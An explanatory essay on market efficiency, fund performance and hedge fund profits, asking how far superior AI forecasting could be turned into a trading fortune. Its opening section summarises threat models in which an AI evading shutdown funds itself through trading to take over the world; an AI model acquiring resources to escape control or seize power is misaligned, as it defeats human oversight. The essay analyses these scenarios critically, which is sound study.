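# Market efficiency as a limit on amassing wealth through superior prediction

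## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Market efficiency is the degree to which prices in a financial market already reflect relevant information. If prices fully reflect a piece of news, a trader who acts on it can expect only the ordinary return for the risk involved. In financial economics, the idea helps explain why so few professional investors do better than a broad index of shares. It has also become contested in the debate about advanced AI. A system that forecast far better than any human could pay for its own growth by trading, provided that prices did not already reflect what it could predict. The open question is how much prices leave out that such a system could predict, and how large a fortune it could build before something stopped it.

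### The dispute

Many accounts of AI risk more or less assume that an AI could make the money it needed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is economic productivity, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 8* glosses as "making money to spend on taking over the world". Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines several hundred million copies of a human-level AI, with skills comparable to those of highly paid people such as quantitative traders, who trade using statistical models. In his scenario, copies that had found servers safe from shutdown could fund themselves through quantitative finance. He says it is hard to say how quickly they would make money in markets, but thinks it quite possible that they would amass huge resources quickly.

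The most direct statement comes from an older essay, Tyler's *The Awakening Marketplace*. It describes a "super trader scenario", in which the first machine intelligence grows out of the problem of allocating the world's financial resources. Tyler writes that a superintelligence "may want to get rich quickly", and that trading shares is one way humans do this. His example is Jim Simons, the mathematician behind the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007. Simons's success shows that superior prediction is profitable, but it is much weaker evidence of how profits grow as prediction improves, which Tyler does not estimate.

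People who build AI have voiced a version of the same hope. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*, recalls a 2019 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "soft promise" to investors that once the company had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. Altman did not say that the return would come from trading.

In online debates about this question, some people have suggested that a general AI could make 2% a day by day-trading, because it could combine many sources of information and anticipate what other traders would do.

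Sceptics start from the premise that the stock market is already fairly efficient. In one fictional scenario built on that premise, an AI with a small bankroll treats trading as a sideline. It gets rich by replacing human cognitive work (software, call centres, advertising, most of the media) and needs several years to reach a few trillion dollars. The scenario assumes an efficient market without arguing for one, so it cannot count as evidence. In Max Tegmark's *The Last Invention of Man*, a story published by Nautilus and written to show how fast an AI could get rich, a team with a self-improving AI also decides against trading. It first considers making "a killing on the stock market", then drops the plan, partly because new rules on derivatives have narrowed its options and partly because selling its own products would pay far better. The team has by then earned 9% an hour on online piecework,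 but that growth stalled within days at about $1 million a day, because tasks were running out and earning more would have attracted attention.

The Business Times column *Is AI the latest 'holy grail' in investing?* raises a different doubt, from a fund manager's perspective. It argues that AI may well find predictive signals, but that the signals may not stay valuable once others can find them too. In much of the disagreement, the two sides are likewise often closer on how well an AI might predict than on how much it would profit from predicting correctly.

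### Ten million dollars at 2% a day

Suppose a forecaster starts with $10 million, earns 2% after all costs on every trading day, and reinvests everything. The capital doubles about every 35 trading days. Over a year of about 252 trading days, it grows about 147-fold (1.02^252 ≈ 147), to roughly $1.47 billion.

| Time | Capital | Profit needed on the last trading day |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 million | – |
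| After one year | $1.5 billion | $29 million |
| After two years | $216 billion | $4.2 billion |
| After three years | $32 trillion | about $620 billion |

The last line is roughly what the United States economy produces in a year. Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* cites an estimate that the ten largest multi-strategy funds, which divide their capital among many independent trading teams, together control gross assets of $2.2 trillion. The account in the example would pass that sum after about two and a half years.

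Nearly all of the $32 trillion comes from reinvestment. If the forecaster withdrew the profit each evening and kept trading the original $10 million, a 2% daily return would bring in $200,000 a day, or about $50 million a year. After three years the forecaster would have about $160 million, including the original stake. The $32 trillion figure assumes that the forecaster could still earn 2% a day when trading $10 billion, and even $10 trillion.

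This growth cannot continue for ever, so the useful questions are what stops it and at what account size. An AI system would have very different powers if its account stalled at $50 million, $5 billion or $500 billion. A sceptic who shows only that $32 trillion is absurd has not said which of these to expect.

### Return, risk and borrowed money

A 2% gain in one day can come from skill, risk or debt, and the vocabulary of finance exists largely to distinguish these sources.

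Return is the gain as a share of the money invested, so $100 that becomes $112 in a year has returned 12%. Part of any return requires no forecasting. If safe government bills pay 4% and shares as a group average 10%, the difference of six percentage points is a risk premium, the extra average return investors receive for bearing risk.

Alpha is a fund's return minus the return expected for its level of risk. If the share index returns its usual 10% in a year, a fund as risky as the index should also return 10%, so a return of 12% includes two points of alpha. If the fund's holdings swing one and a half times as much as the index, it should return 13%, which is the 4% risk-free return plus one and a half times the index's 6% premium over that rate. The same 12% is then an alpha of minus one point and shows no skill, even though the fund beat the index.

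The same mistake can arise in claims about AI. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports a test in which researchers at Tsinghua University had AI models trade Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to 10 April 2026. The researchers removed anything that identified the companies, so that the models could not draw on remembered history. A portfolio run by the model Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, against 36.9% for the CSI 300 index, while one run by the model Kimi lost 24.2%. The 48-point gap between Qwen and the index counts as evidence of alpha only if it remains after adjusting for the portfolio's risks. Klement himself concludes that AI cannot pick stocks.

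Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, or how widely they scatter around their average. If returns follow a bell curve with an average of 12% and a volatility of 16%, about two years in three should fall between a loss of 4% and a gain of 28%. The Sharpe ratio is the average yearly return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility. With a risk-free rate of 4%, the ratio here is (12% − 4%) / 16% = 0.5. Unlike any real fund, the account in the example makes exactly 2% every day, so its volatility is zero and its Sharpe ratio has no upper limit.

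Leverage is total positions divided by the trader's own capital. A trader with $100 who borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares has a leverage of 4, so a 0.5% rise in the shares earns 2% on the capital, before interest. With that leverage, the forecaster in the example could reach 2% a day with forecasts that would earn only 0.5% a day without it. Losses multiply in the same way. According to the Hindustan Times article, many multi-strategy funds make a team start selling once its losses pass 5%, and may close the team down beyond 7.5%. With a leverage of 4, a 1.9% fall in the positions is enough to lose 7.5% of the capital.

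To profit from a price that is too high, a trader must make a short sale, which means selling a borrowed asset. Someone who borrows a share, sells it at $50 and buys it back at $40 keeps $10, less the lender's fee. If the share rises to $120 instead, the trader loses $70 plus the fee, and the potential loss has no limit because the price can keep rising.

A trader's edge is the expected profit on a trade, before trading costs, from a forecast more accurate than the one implied by the price. If a share costs $50 and a correct forecast puts its expected value tomorrow at $51, the edge is $1, or 2%.

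### What "efficient" means

The economist Eugene Fama gave the subject its standard form in 1970, in *Efficient Capital Markets: A Review of Theory and Empirical Work*. Popular summaries, such as the newsletter *The Efficient Markets Hypothesis (EMH)*, tend to render his thesis as the claim that prices perfectly reflect all available information. Fama's scheme is more useful than that, because it distinguishes which information prices reflect:

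- In the weak form, prices reflect the record of past prices. Studying a chart of a drug company's shares earns no alpha.
- In the semi-strong form, prices reflect all public information. Reading the company's accounts, patents and press releases earns no alpha either.
- In the strong form, prices reflect private information as well. Even a doctor running the company's unpublished drug trial could not profit from the results.

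An AI that used only public sources would challenge the semi-strong form, which is less clear-cut for such a system than for a human analyst. A powerful forecaster might infer the likely result of the trial from thousands of scattered public facts that nobody had put together. Although the facts are public, the price could hardly reflect a conclusion that no trader had drawn from them. An AI with access to private messages or search records would challenge only the strong form, and might well be breaking the law.

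No market can be perfectly efficient if information costs money to gather. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz presented this as a paradox, which an essay published by the World Economic Forum (2015) retells. Prices become accurate only because skilled investors work to correct them, but if prices were fully accurate, that work would earn nothing and the investors would stop. Some mispricing must therefore remain to pay those who look for it, though the paradox does not determine how much.

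"The market is efficient" can also mean several things largely unrelated to Fama's forms, and people arguing about AI tend to shift from one meaning to another.

Market efficiency can mean that prices are right, so that a share costs what the best possible estimate of the company's future payments would justify. Prices could be badly wrong in this sense without offering anyone an easy profit. A report from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, describes a possible future in which trading systems predict returns purely from the behaviour of other AI systems. Such a market would process information superbly, but its prices would no longer depend on the businesses themselves. The scenario is speculative but coherent, and an investor who knew what those businesses were truly worth might wait a very long time to profit from that knowledge.

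A more modest claim is that prices are hard to beat. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, think economists should have called the idea the "inexploitable prices hypothesis". They compare a market price to an advanced alien's guess at the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The guess will be off, but no human can say whether it is too high or too low. On this reading, a market is efficient relative to a particular trader. Similarly, an amateur cannot improve on the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, but the chess program Stockfish can. Decades of failure by human investors therefore leave open whether a much stronger forecaster would fail too. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention exceptions among humans, friends who made good money by seeing the effect of the COVID lockdowns on share prices before others did.

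Another claim is that prices are hard to beat at scale. Suppose that a share trades at $10 and one forecaster alone knows that it will be worth $20 once a drug trial reports. Only so many owners will sell below $20, and each purchase pushes the price closer to $20. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, extracting the money uses up the mispricing. Greater certainty about the $20 does not create more sellers at $10, so this limit, unlike the previous one, cannot be overcome by better forecasting alone. A good reply is that a system that can add computing power can move on to other mispriced shares far faster than a human team could. Its fortune then depends on how many mispricings exist, how much money it can make from each and how fast new ones appear.

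### From forecast to fortune

A trader must complete eight steps to turn better predictions into great wealth, and the growth in the $10 million example could fail at any of them.

1. Find a mispricing. A trading signal generally indicates that some other market participant is making an error, as the finance newsletter Capital Gains observes, so there must be errors left to find and a forecast good enough to find them.
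2. Judge the size of the prize, since trading profits above the ordinary reward for risk have to come from somebody else's pocket.
3. Size the bet. Stakes that are too small waste the edge, and stakes that are too large can ruin a trader whose forecasts are good.
4. Execute the trade without moving the price so far that the edge disappears.
5. Keep counterparties, who have every reason to stop dealing with someone who always wins.
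6. Scale up from millions to billions while the rate of return holds.
7. Survive the losses that arrive before a correct forecast pays off.
8. Stay ahead of rivals who copy the method or build forecasters of their own.

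## What tests of market efficiency show about finding an edge

Economists test market efficiency indirectly because they can't compare a share's price with its true value, which nobody knows. They look for price movements that somebody could have predicted, or for investors who beat the market more often than chance would explain.

### Why well-anticipated prices move unpredictably

Paul Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015) supplied the theory behind the oldest tests. If traders could see that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, and its price would rise today instead. Tomorrow's price change can therefore come only from unexpected news.

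Take a company whose shares will be worth $20 if its drug wins approval and $10 if it fails, with even odds. The price is $15. Tomorrow an expert panel will vote on the drug. A good vote will raise the odds of approval to 80% and the price to $18, and a bad vote will lower them to 20% and $12. Either vote is equally likely, so the average of tomorrow's possible prices is $15, which is today's price. In symbols, with V for the eventual value and E for the best forecast at a given date:

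E_t[P_(t+1)] = E_t[E_(t+1)[V]] = E_t[V] = P_t

The expected change in the price is zero, however much the price jumps. Mathematicians call such a series a martingale. Samuelson also treated the more general case in which the price rises by a constant average percentage over time, which allows for the ordinary return on an investment.

Early tests mostly supported him. In the 1960s, Fama studied the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index and found an average correlation of about 0.03 between one day's price change and the next day's, which means that yesterday's change explains about 0.1% of the variation in today's.

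Samuelson's result depends on whose forecast sets the price. A trader who knew how the panel would vote could put the odds at 80% today and pay $15 for a share worth $18 on average. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (Barucca and Morone, 2025) describes a definition of efficiency by the economists Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger that accounts for this. Under their definition, a market is efficient relative to a particular set of forecasting models, and a predictable pattern can exist until enough traders discover it.

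### How fast prices absorb news

Event studies test the semi-strong form of market efficiency, in which prices reflect all public information. The researcher takes many companies that had the same kind of news, aligns their share returns by announcement date and subtracts the part of each return explained by the market's movement. Averaging across companies cancels out unrelated news. If prices absorb the news at once, the average cumulative return should jump on the day of the announcement and stay flat afterwards.

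Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll published the classic test of market efficiency in 1969, using 940 share splits on the New York Stock Exchange. Companies tend to split their shares after doing well, and these shares had beaten the market before the split. On average, they did not beat it afterwards, so investors who waited for the split before buying had missed the gain.

Later researchers could time price reactions more precisely. In *Market Efficiency in Real Time*, Jeffrey Busse and Clifton Green (2002) measured how quickly share prices responded to on-air reports about companies on the television channel CNBC. Prices began to respond within seconds and absorbed positive reports within about a minute. Traders who acted within 15 seconds made small profits. A trader whose only advantage is reading the news quickly now competes with automated trading programs.

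Event studies, though, test only how quickly prices react to information that arrived at an identifiable moment. They cannot detect a conclusion that people failed to draw from evidence spread across thousands of public documents, because it has no announcement date.

### How many professionals beat the index

If prices leave out much information that skilled people can find, professional investors should find some of it. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) dates the earliest study of their record to 1933, when Alfred Cowles found that even the best forecasters' results were probably due to chance.

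The best-known running count is SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active), from S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500 share index. The latest edition, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* by Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), covers the first half of this year. The table also includes figures for longer periods from three other sources: Edwards's *SPIVA By the Numbers*, The Daily Upside's *Have We Been Looking at Active Performance All Wrong?* (15 years), and Ro's *Most stock-picking pros underperformed in 2025's market rollercoaster* (2026; 20 years).

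| Period | US large-company funds that trailed the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 67% |
| One year (2025) | 79% |
| Three years to the end of 2025 | 67% |
| Five years to the end of 2025 | 89% |
| 15 years | about 90% |
| 20 years to the end of 2025 | 93% |

In 25 years of records, Ganti reports, most of these funds beat the index in only three.

S&P's method makes funds look slightly worse than they are. It takes every fund on sale at the start of a period and counts as winners only those that both survived and beat the index. A fund that did well for years and then closed or merged therefore counts as a loser. According to Ganti, closures account for most of the failures among "large-cap core" funds over 20 years. Leaving closed funds out would distort the results more, since funds usually close after doing badly.

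*Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes three corrections that Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley have proposed. They include a closed fund's actual returns up to its exit, weight funds by the money in them, and compare them with real index-tracking funds instead of an index that charges no fees. With these corrections, The Daily Upside reports, 43% of the money in US share funds outperformed over the five years to 2024, still a minority but more than the 15% in SPIVA. A trade group for active managers backed the study, and S&P earns fees from funds that track its indexes, so both sides have an interest in the result. Weighting by fund size looks sound, because large funds have lately done much better than small ones. In 2025, by Ganti's figures, large-cap core funds returned 19.7% weighted by assets and 14.3% weighted equally.

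Fees explain part of the shortfall. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty's *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* found that 87% of share funds trailed their benchmarks after fees over the ten years to the end of 2025, and 71% trailed them before fees. Trading costs still reduce the before-fee returns.

### Separating skill from luck

In 1968, Michael Jensen adjusted fund returns for risk, which counting winners does not do. His study, which gave alpha its modern meaning, covered 115 American funds from 1945 to 1964. He estimated what each fund should have earned given how strongly it moved with the market. On average, the funds fell short of these estimates by about 1.1% a year after expenses, and by about 0.4% with expenses added back.

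A few managers could be brilliant even if the average is near zero. If so, last year's best funds should tend to do well again. Mark Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, sorted funds each year by their previous year's return. The top tenth went on to beat the bottom tenth by about 8 percentage points a year, but more than half of that gap came from the kinds of shares the funds held, chiefly shares that had recently risen and kept rising for a while. Expenses and trading costs explained some of the rest, and most of what remained came from the worst funds continuing to do badly.

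Recent data also show little persistence in fund performance. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, only 4.5% of top-half large-company funds stayed in the top half over a five-year period. If the rankings were reshuffled at random each year, about 6.25% would stay there for the next four years (½ × ½ × ½ × ½).

Ranking funds on a single year is a weak test, however, because a year's return is mostly noise. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, instead used whole fund histories from 1984 to 2006. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns, which kept the funds' volatility but removed any skill. They then drew months at random from these adjusted returns, with replacement, and measured every fund's alpha again, repeating this 10,000 times. The results show how good the luckiest managers would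 look if none had skill, and the real managers can be compared with them.

After costs, the top funds did no better than luck alone would produce, and few funds had enough skill to cover what they charged. With expense ratios added back, returns were more extreme at both ends than luck would produce, so some managers did have skill and others destroyed value. Fama and French estimated that true alpha before these expenses had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, which puts only about one fund in 44 above 2.5% a year.

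The economist John Cochrane explains in notes on the paper that luck averages out over time, so the spread it causes in funds' average returns should shrink with the square root of the number of periods. Suppose each fund's return differs from its benchmark by 5% in a typical year. Over 20 years, luck alone would spread the funds' average alphas by about 1.1% (5% / √20). Adding a 1.25% spread in true alphas would widen the total to about 1.7%, which is easy to detect across a thousand funds. Skill is much harder to detect in a single fund, where a manager with a true alpha of 2.5% would need about 16 years for the average to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

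Fama and French may have underestimated managers' skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, traced a flaw in their method to funds with short histories. For a fund with 23 months of data, the random draw sometimes picks only 11 of them, and so few months can produce a very impressive record by chance. The simulated managers, who have no skill, then look too good, which makes real skill harder to detect. An earlier method, from Robert Kosowski and colleagues, has the opposite fault and finds skill where there is none. With the flaw repaired, the evidence for skill falls between the results of the two methods. The choice of method matters less for British funds. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) found that the average manager failed to outperform after fees under both methods.

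Fund returns cannot reveal skill at all if, as Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed in 2004, investors pour money into a good manager's fund until it grows too large to beat the market. Even a gifted manager would then end up with an alpha of zero after fees. Fama and French reply that most funds do worse than that, with true alphas below zero. Their evidence counts against the model as a description of the whole industry, but size could still hide skill in a particular fund.

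### Patterns that should not be there

The case against efficiency rests mainly on anomalies, which are patterns in returns that the standard models of risk do not explain.

Momentum is the hardest to dismiss. Shares that have done well or badly over the past year tend to continue that way for some months. Fama and French measure this by buying recent winners, selling recent losers short and updating the selection every month. From 1984 to 2006 this earned an average of 0.79% a month, or about 9.5% a year before trading costs. Its Sharpe ratio was about 0.63, against 0.51 for holding the market. That is a real advantage, but on $10 million it would have earned about $950,000 in a year, compared with nearly $1.5 billion for the account growing at 2% a day.

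Drift after earnings announcements is more direct evidence against market efficiency, because it is the kind of slow reaction to public news that event studies are designed to detect. Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas (1989) ranked companies by how far their reported profits differed from what past profits suggested. Over the 60 trading days after the profits became public, shares in the tenth of companies with the best surprises outperformed shares in the tenth with the worst by about 4.2%.

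Robert Shiller's objection concerns the market as a whole. In 1981 he compared share prices with the value, discounted to the present, of the dividends that companies went on to pay. Call the price P and that later-known value P*. If P is a rational forecast of P*, then P* equals P plus an error that nobody could have predicted, and:

variance of P* = variance of P + variance of the error

A good forecast must therefore vary less than the thing it forecasts. Shiller found that prices had varied five to thirteen times too much. Critics replied that managers smooth dividends, which makes P* vary less than companies' real prospects, and that investors may reasonably discount the future more heavily in bad times. The exact multiple has not held up, but few economists now think that dividend news alone explains how much prices move.

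### Are the anomalies real?

Researchers have published hundreds of anomalies, and some are bound to be due to chance. If they test 452 worthless patterns, and each has a one-in-20 chance of passing by luck, about 23 will pass.

*Replicating Anomalies* (Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang, 2020) retested 452 published anomalies under stricter rules. These limited the influence of the very smallest companies, which make up about 60% of listed shares but only about 3% of the market's value. Under these rules, 65% of the anomalies failed the ordinary one-in-20 test of statistical significance, and 82% failed a tougher test that allowed for the number of anomalies tried.

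Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* More than 80% of the 153 patterns they studied across 93 countries replicated. Much of the difference comes from what the two teams counted. Jensen and his co-authors left out patterns that the original studies had never claimed were significant, measured returns after allowing for market risk, and estimated all the patterns together, so that evidence for one could support closely related ones.

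Both teams may be right about their own question. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen have the better evidence that most of the patterns were more than flukes. For someone hoping to make a fortune, the treatment of tiny companies matters more, because a trader can't invest much money in a pattern that is profitable in only 3% of the market. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen also found that the 153 patterns fall into only 13 groups, so using all of them would give a trader far fewer than 153 independent bets. The returns are also calculated on paper, before most trading costs, and have often been lower since the patterns were published.

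### Mispricing or a reward for risk?

Even an anomaly that survives every retest may not be a mistake in prices. To say that a return is too high, a researcher needs a model of how high it should have been. Every test of efficiency is therefore also a test of that model, and economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* (Sims 1980) makes the related point about Samuelson's theory that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales. For instance, if investors demand a larger reward for holding shares in a recession, returns will be partly predictable without any error in prices.

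When a fund holds companies of a different size from those in its index, the effect on its returns can look like skill or incompetence. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Mid-Year 2025* (2025), only 22% of small-company funds trailed their index in the first half of 2025. A year later the figure was 69%. Managers are unlikely to have become that much less skilled in 12 months. Small-company funds can also hold some larger companies, which did much better than small ones in the first period and much worse in the second.

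The same thing happens with alpha. Imagine a fund that moves one for one with the market and returns 5.2% a year more than it. Half of its exposure is to "value", the tendency of shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts to outperform, and it has an exposure of 0.3 to momentum. From 1984 to 2006, in Fama and French's data, value paid 0.40% a month and momentum 0.79%. Treating the two as unrelated, the sums are:

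| What the model allows for | Expected extra return | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk only | 0% | 5.2% |
| Market and value | 0.5 × 0.40% × 12 = 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Market, value and momentum | 2.4% + 0.3 × 0.79% × 12 = 5.2% | 0% |

The same fund manager looks brilliant in one row and ordinary in the other. Which row is right depends on why value and momentum shares earn extra returns. The extra return on cheap companies may be a risk premium if they are the ones most likely to fail in a slump, but it is a mispricing if investors simply dislike dull companies. Fama and French don't take a side, and treat value and momentum as benchmarks that anyone could have followed without picking shares.

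Barucca and Morone cite Robert Jarrow and Martin Larsson, who define market efficiency so that it can be tested without assuming a particular model of risk. An arbitrage, or a strategy that does better than the market portfolio whatever happens, would disprove efficiency in this sense, but few real trading strategies meet either standard.

The problem also matters much less over short periods. The market premium in Fama and French's data is about 0.03% a day, so almost all plausible models of risk lead to the same conclusion about a price that jumps 5% in a minute. A risk premium could not explain the returns of a trader who made 2% every day. The problem mainly affects slow patterns that return a few percent a year, which include most of the famous anomalies.

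These tests measure how human investors and their tools performed against one another, mostly after costs, not how accurate anyone's forecasts were in absolute terms. A fund manager with an alpha of zero may have forecast badly or very well, as long as the people on the other side of the trades forecast about as well.

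## How much trading profit there is to win

How much a better forecaster could earn by trading depends on why anyone profits from information at all and how much traders make from it now.

### Why information still pays

Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) turned their paradox into a model of how much mispricing must remain. In the model, a share will pay an uncertain amount u = θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ by paying c for research, but nobody can learn ε. Informed traders pay for the research, and uninformed traders look only at the price.

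When the research is favourable, informed traders buy and the price rises, so uninformed traders can partly infer the good news without paying for the research. They could infer it perfectly if the supply of shares were fixed. In the model, supply varies at random, as it would if some owners sold because they needed cash, so a high price might mean either good news or that few people happened to be selling.

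If research earned more than it cost, more traders would pay for it. Their trades would make the price more informative, and the advantage of doing research would shrink. The process stops when the two groups are equally well off:

e^(ac) × (uncertainty of the informed / uncertainty of the uninformed) = 1

Here a measures traders' dislike of risk, and uncertainty means the standard deviation of the share's payoff, given what each trader knows. Rearranging gives the value of the research to a trader, which in equilibrium equals its cost:

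c = (1/a) × ln(uncertainty of the uninformed / uncertainty of the informed)

Suppose each trader has $1 million and a is 0.000003 per dollar. Such a trader would pay about $3,700 to avoid tossing a coin for $50,000. Suppose also that research costs c = $20,000, and that θ and ε each have a standard deviation of $10. Then ac = 0.06, so uninformed traders must be e^0.06, or about 1.062, times as uncertain as informed ones.

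| What a trader knows | Uncertainty about the payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither the price nor the research | $14.14 |
| The price | $10.62 |
| The price and the research | $10.00 |

The price already conveys about 87% of the variation in θ. The remaining 13% is what pays for the research.

If one trader had an AI system that did the same research for $200, the research would still be worth $20,000, because a single small trader hardly affects the price. The trader would keep $19,800, or about 2% of the account. If everyone's cost fell to $200, the price would reflect 99.9% of the variation in θ, and the research would be worth only $200. A trader therefore gains from cheaper research only while few others have it, and the gain cannot exceed what rivals pay for theirs.

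The profit from better research has no such ceiling. Suppose the system could also predict much of ε, which no human can do, and reduced the uncertainty from $10 to $5. By the same formula, this would be worth ln(10.62/5) / 0.000003, or about $250,000, a quarter of the account. The formula assumes that the trader's own orders do not move the price, which is plausible for a $1 million account but not for a $1 billion one.

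In the model, if the random variation in supply doubles, twice as many traders can afford to be informed, and the price stays exactly as accurate. Informed traders therefore profit from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, and their total profit depends on how much of this trading there is. Without it, the price would reveal what informed traders had learned, and the original paradox would return.

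### Who keeps the profit

Most professional traders manage other people's money, so the profits from a good forecast may go to the manager, the investors or both. In Berk and Green's model, investors add money to a good fund until they earn no alpha, so the manager keeps all the profits. For example, a fund's alpha before fees might be 4% when it is tiny and fall by one percentage point for every $1 billion it manages, because larger trades get worse prices. If the manager charges 2%, the fund grows to $2 billion, where alpha before fees is also 2%, and the manager collects $40 million a year.

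In this example, $2 billion is also the fund's capacity, beyond which more capital no longer raises total profit. At $3 billion, the alpha would be only 1% and the profit $30 million. A fund's dollar profit is therefore a better measure of the manager's skill than its percentage return. Berk and Jules van Binsbergen later measured skill this way, multiplying each American mutual fund's alpha before fees by the fund's size. In 2015 they estimated a modest average of about $3.2 million a year per fund.

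In *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management*, Gârleanu and Pedersen (2018) model a market in which investors keep some of the profit. Investors must spend money to find out which managers are informed, and they would not do so unless they earned it back. Managers and investors bargain over the fee and split the value of the information equally. For an investor with $100,000, at the level of mispricing the model treats as reasonable, the information is worth about $2,000. The manager receives $1,000 as a fee, and the other $1,000 covers the investor's search costs.

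Gârleanu and Pedersen call such markets "efficiently inefficient" because the mispricing is just large enough to pay for research and for finding good researchers. They estimate the mispricing at about 6%, meaning that someone who knows only the price is about 6% more uncertain than someone with the research, as in the $20,000 example. Their model, unlike Berk and Green's, fits the finding that large institutions tend to choose managers who outperform those chosen by small investors. An AI trading its own money would keep both the fee and the investor's share, but it would have to start with much less capital than a large fund.

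### One trader's alpha is another's loss

William Sharpe's *The Arithmetic of Active Management* shows that active investors as a group can't beat the market, even before costs. Sharpe defines passive investors as those who hold every share in proportion to its market value, and active investors as everyone else. If the market returns 10%, passive investors earn 10% before costs. Active investors own the rest of the same market, so as a group they must earn 10% too. After costs they earn less than passive investors, because research and trading cost more than holding an index.

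However good its forecasts are, a forecaster that keeps growing runs short of other investors' money to win. Suppose that active investors hold $50 billion and together earn the market's return of 10%, or $5 billion. If a gifted forecaster with $10 billion earns 15%, the others must share the remaining $3.5 billion, a return of 8.75%. If the forecaster grows to $40 billion and still earns 15%, it makes $6 billion. That is $1 billion more than the whole group earned, so the investors who hold the other $10 billion must lose 10%.

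Sharpe notes that active traders can also profit from passive investors by selling them shares they have to buy, for example when a company joins an index. The active investors who lose need not be professionals, since Sharpe counts every individual who picks shares as active. His arithmetic does not measure how much money passes from losers to winners.

Kenneth French estimated in 2008 that American investors spent an average of about 0.67% of the market's value each year from 1980 to 2006 trying to beat the market. He compared the fees and trading costs they paid with what they would have paid to hold the whole market passively. Much of the difference went on salaries, offices and computers, so the figure measures spending rather than anyone's profit.

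### What hedge funds earn

Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people, provide the largest total. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025* reports that the investment firm LCH Investments estimated their 2025 gains at a record $543 billion after fees, of which the 20 most successful managers made $115.8 billion. Hedge Fund Alpha gives LCH's 2024 estimate as $289 billion. LCH's running total since 1969 rose by only $440 billion between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so the 2025 figure may be about $100 billion too high.

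Much of this money is ordinary reward for taking risk. TCI, the London fund that made the largest gain, earned $18.9 billion for its investors on a return of 27.8%. Institutional Investor describes the fund as essentially a concentrated portfolio of listed shares, with no short sales. The S&P 500 returned about 18% that year, and at that rate the same capital would have made about $12 billion. Only the remaining $7 billion or so could be alpha, and it is impossible to tell from a single year how much of that was luck.

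Other funds did well without much forecasting. Kumar (2026) reports in *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025* that Bridgewater's All Weather strategy, which spreads risk across several kinds of asset, returned 20%. The main funds of Citadel and Millennium, two of the best-known trading firms, each returned a little over 10%.

A rough calculation can separate risk from skill for the whole industry. An index of hedge funds returned 12.6% in 2025, so gains of $543 billion imply capital of about $4.3 trillion. Suppose that safe bills paid 4% and shares 18%, a difference of 14 points. The alpha then depends on how strongly hedge funds move with the share market:

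| Movement for each 1% move in shares | Return expected without skill | Alpha after fees | Alpha in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 8.2% | 4.4% | $190 billion |
| 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.6% | $70 billion |
| 0.6% | 12.4% | 0.2% | $9 billion |

The same calculation gives no alpha for 2024, when shares returned about 25% and bills about 5%. Even with the lowest exposure in the table, hedge funds should have earned 11% without any alpha, but they earned $289 billion, only about 7% of the roughly $4 trillion they managed.

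The available trading profit should also include fees, because an AI trading its own money would not pay them. The Star's *Hedge funds have charged almost US$2 trillion in fees since 1969* (2025) reports LCH's estimate that managers have kept about half of their trading profits. At the traditional rate of 2% of capital plus a fifth of the gains, fees would have been about $220 billion in 2025 and $150 billion in 2024. Assuming the lowest exposure in the table, alpha before fees comes to about $410 billion in 2025 and nearly zero in 2024, or about $200 billion a year on average. This is a generous estimate for the industry, since alpha is lower at higher exposures. The winning funds together made more than this, because the estimate subtracts the other funds' losses.

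### What market makers earn

Market makers are firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell. A firm that offers to buy a share at $49.99 and sell it at $50.01 earns two cents whenever it does both. Customers pay the two cents to trade immediately. The firm loses money when its customers know more than it does, a cost that economists call adverse selection. Better forecasts would reduce these losses, so some of a market maker's revenue is a reward for prediction and the rest is payment for a service.

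Three of the largest of these firms took in about $64 billion in trading revenue in 2025, an unusually good year for them. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) put Jane Street's trading revenue at $39.6 billion, 11% more than JPMorgan's. The trade publication Hedgeweek reported about $12.3 billion for Hudson River Trading and $12.2 billion for Citadel Securities.

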